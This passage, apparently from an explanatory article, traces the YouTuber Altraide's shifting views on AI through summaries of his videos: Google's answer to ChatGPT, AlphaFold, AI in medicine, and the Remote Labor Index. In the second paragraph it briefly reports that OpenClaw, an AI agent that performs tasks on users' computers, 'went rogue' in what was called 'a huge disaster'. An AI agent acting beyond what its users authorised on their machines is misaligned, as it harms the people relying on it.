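Altraide promised "self learning" AI in his early video titles and is more sceptical in his recent ones. The evidence for his views in between is weak because it is mostly machine-written summaries, which may not reflect his words.

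"Google Strikes Back (The AI Wars)" covers Google's response to ChatGPT. TwinMind's summary, *Google Strikes Back (The AI Wars)*, weighs more productive tools against the risks of a rushed release. It also includes a passage on AlphaFold's predictions, so the channel did cover that system, although no known title mentions it. "Are we all wrong about AI?" (19 September 2024) is more positive. According to Recall's *Are We All Wrong About AI?* (2024), it describes uses of AI in medicine, battery research and the conservation of Australian kelp, and ends with the hope that viewers will see AI less negatively.

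In February 2026 Altraide covered the Remote Labor Index in *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)*. According to TheTVDB's description of the video (2026), AI may be one of the most transformative technologies of the century, "but just not yet". The following month he covered OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, in *How The Internet's Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue*. TheTVDB's description of that video (2026) calls the OpenClaw episode both proof that such agents could be the future and "a huge disaster".

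Altraide seems to have changed his emphasis more than his mind. His forecasts in 2017 were already modest, and his caution in 2026 is about timing. Summify's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)*, another machine summary, is relevant to the games because it contrasts reinforcement learning, as a way of understanding the world, with language models that merely mimic language. If the video draws the same contrast, it is out of date, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models. None of these summaries or descriptions mentions AlphaGo, so it is unknown whether Altraide still sees its wins as a step towards general AI.
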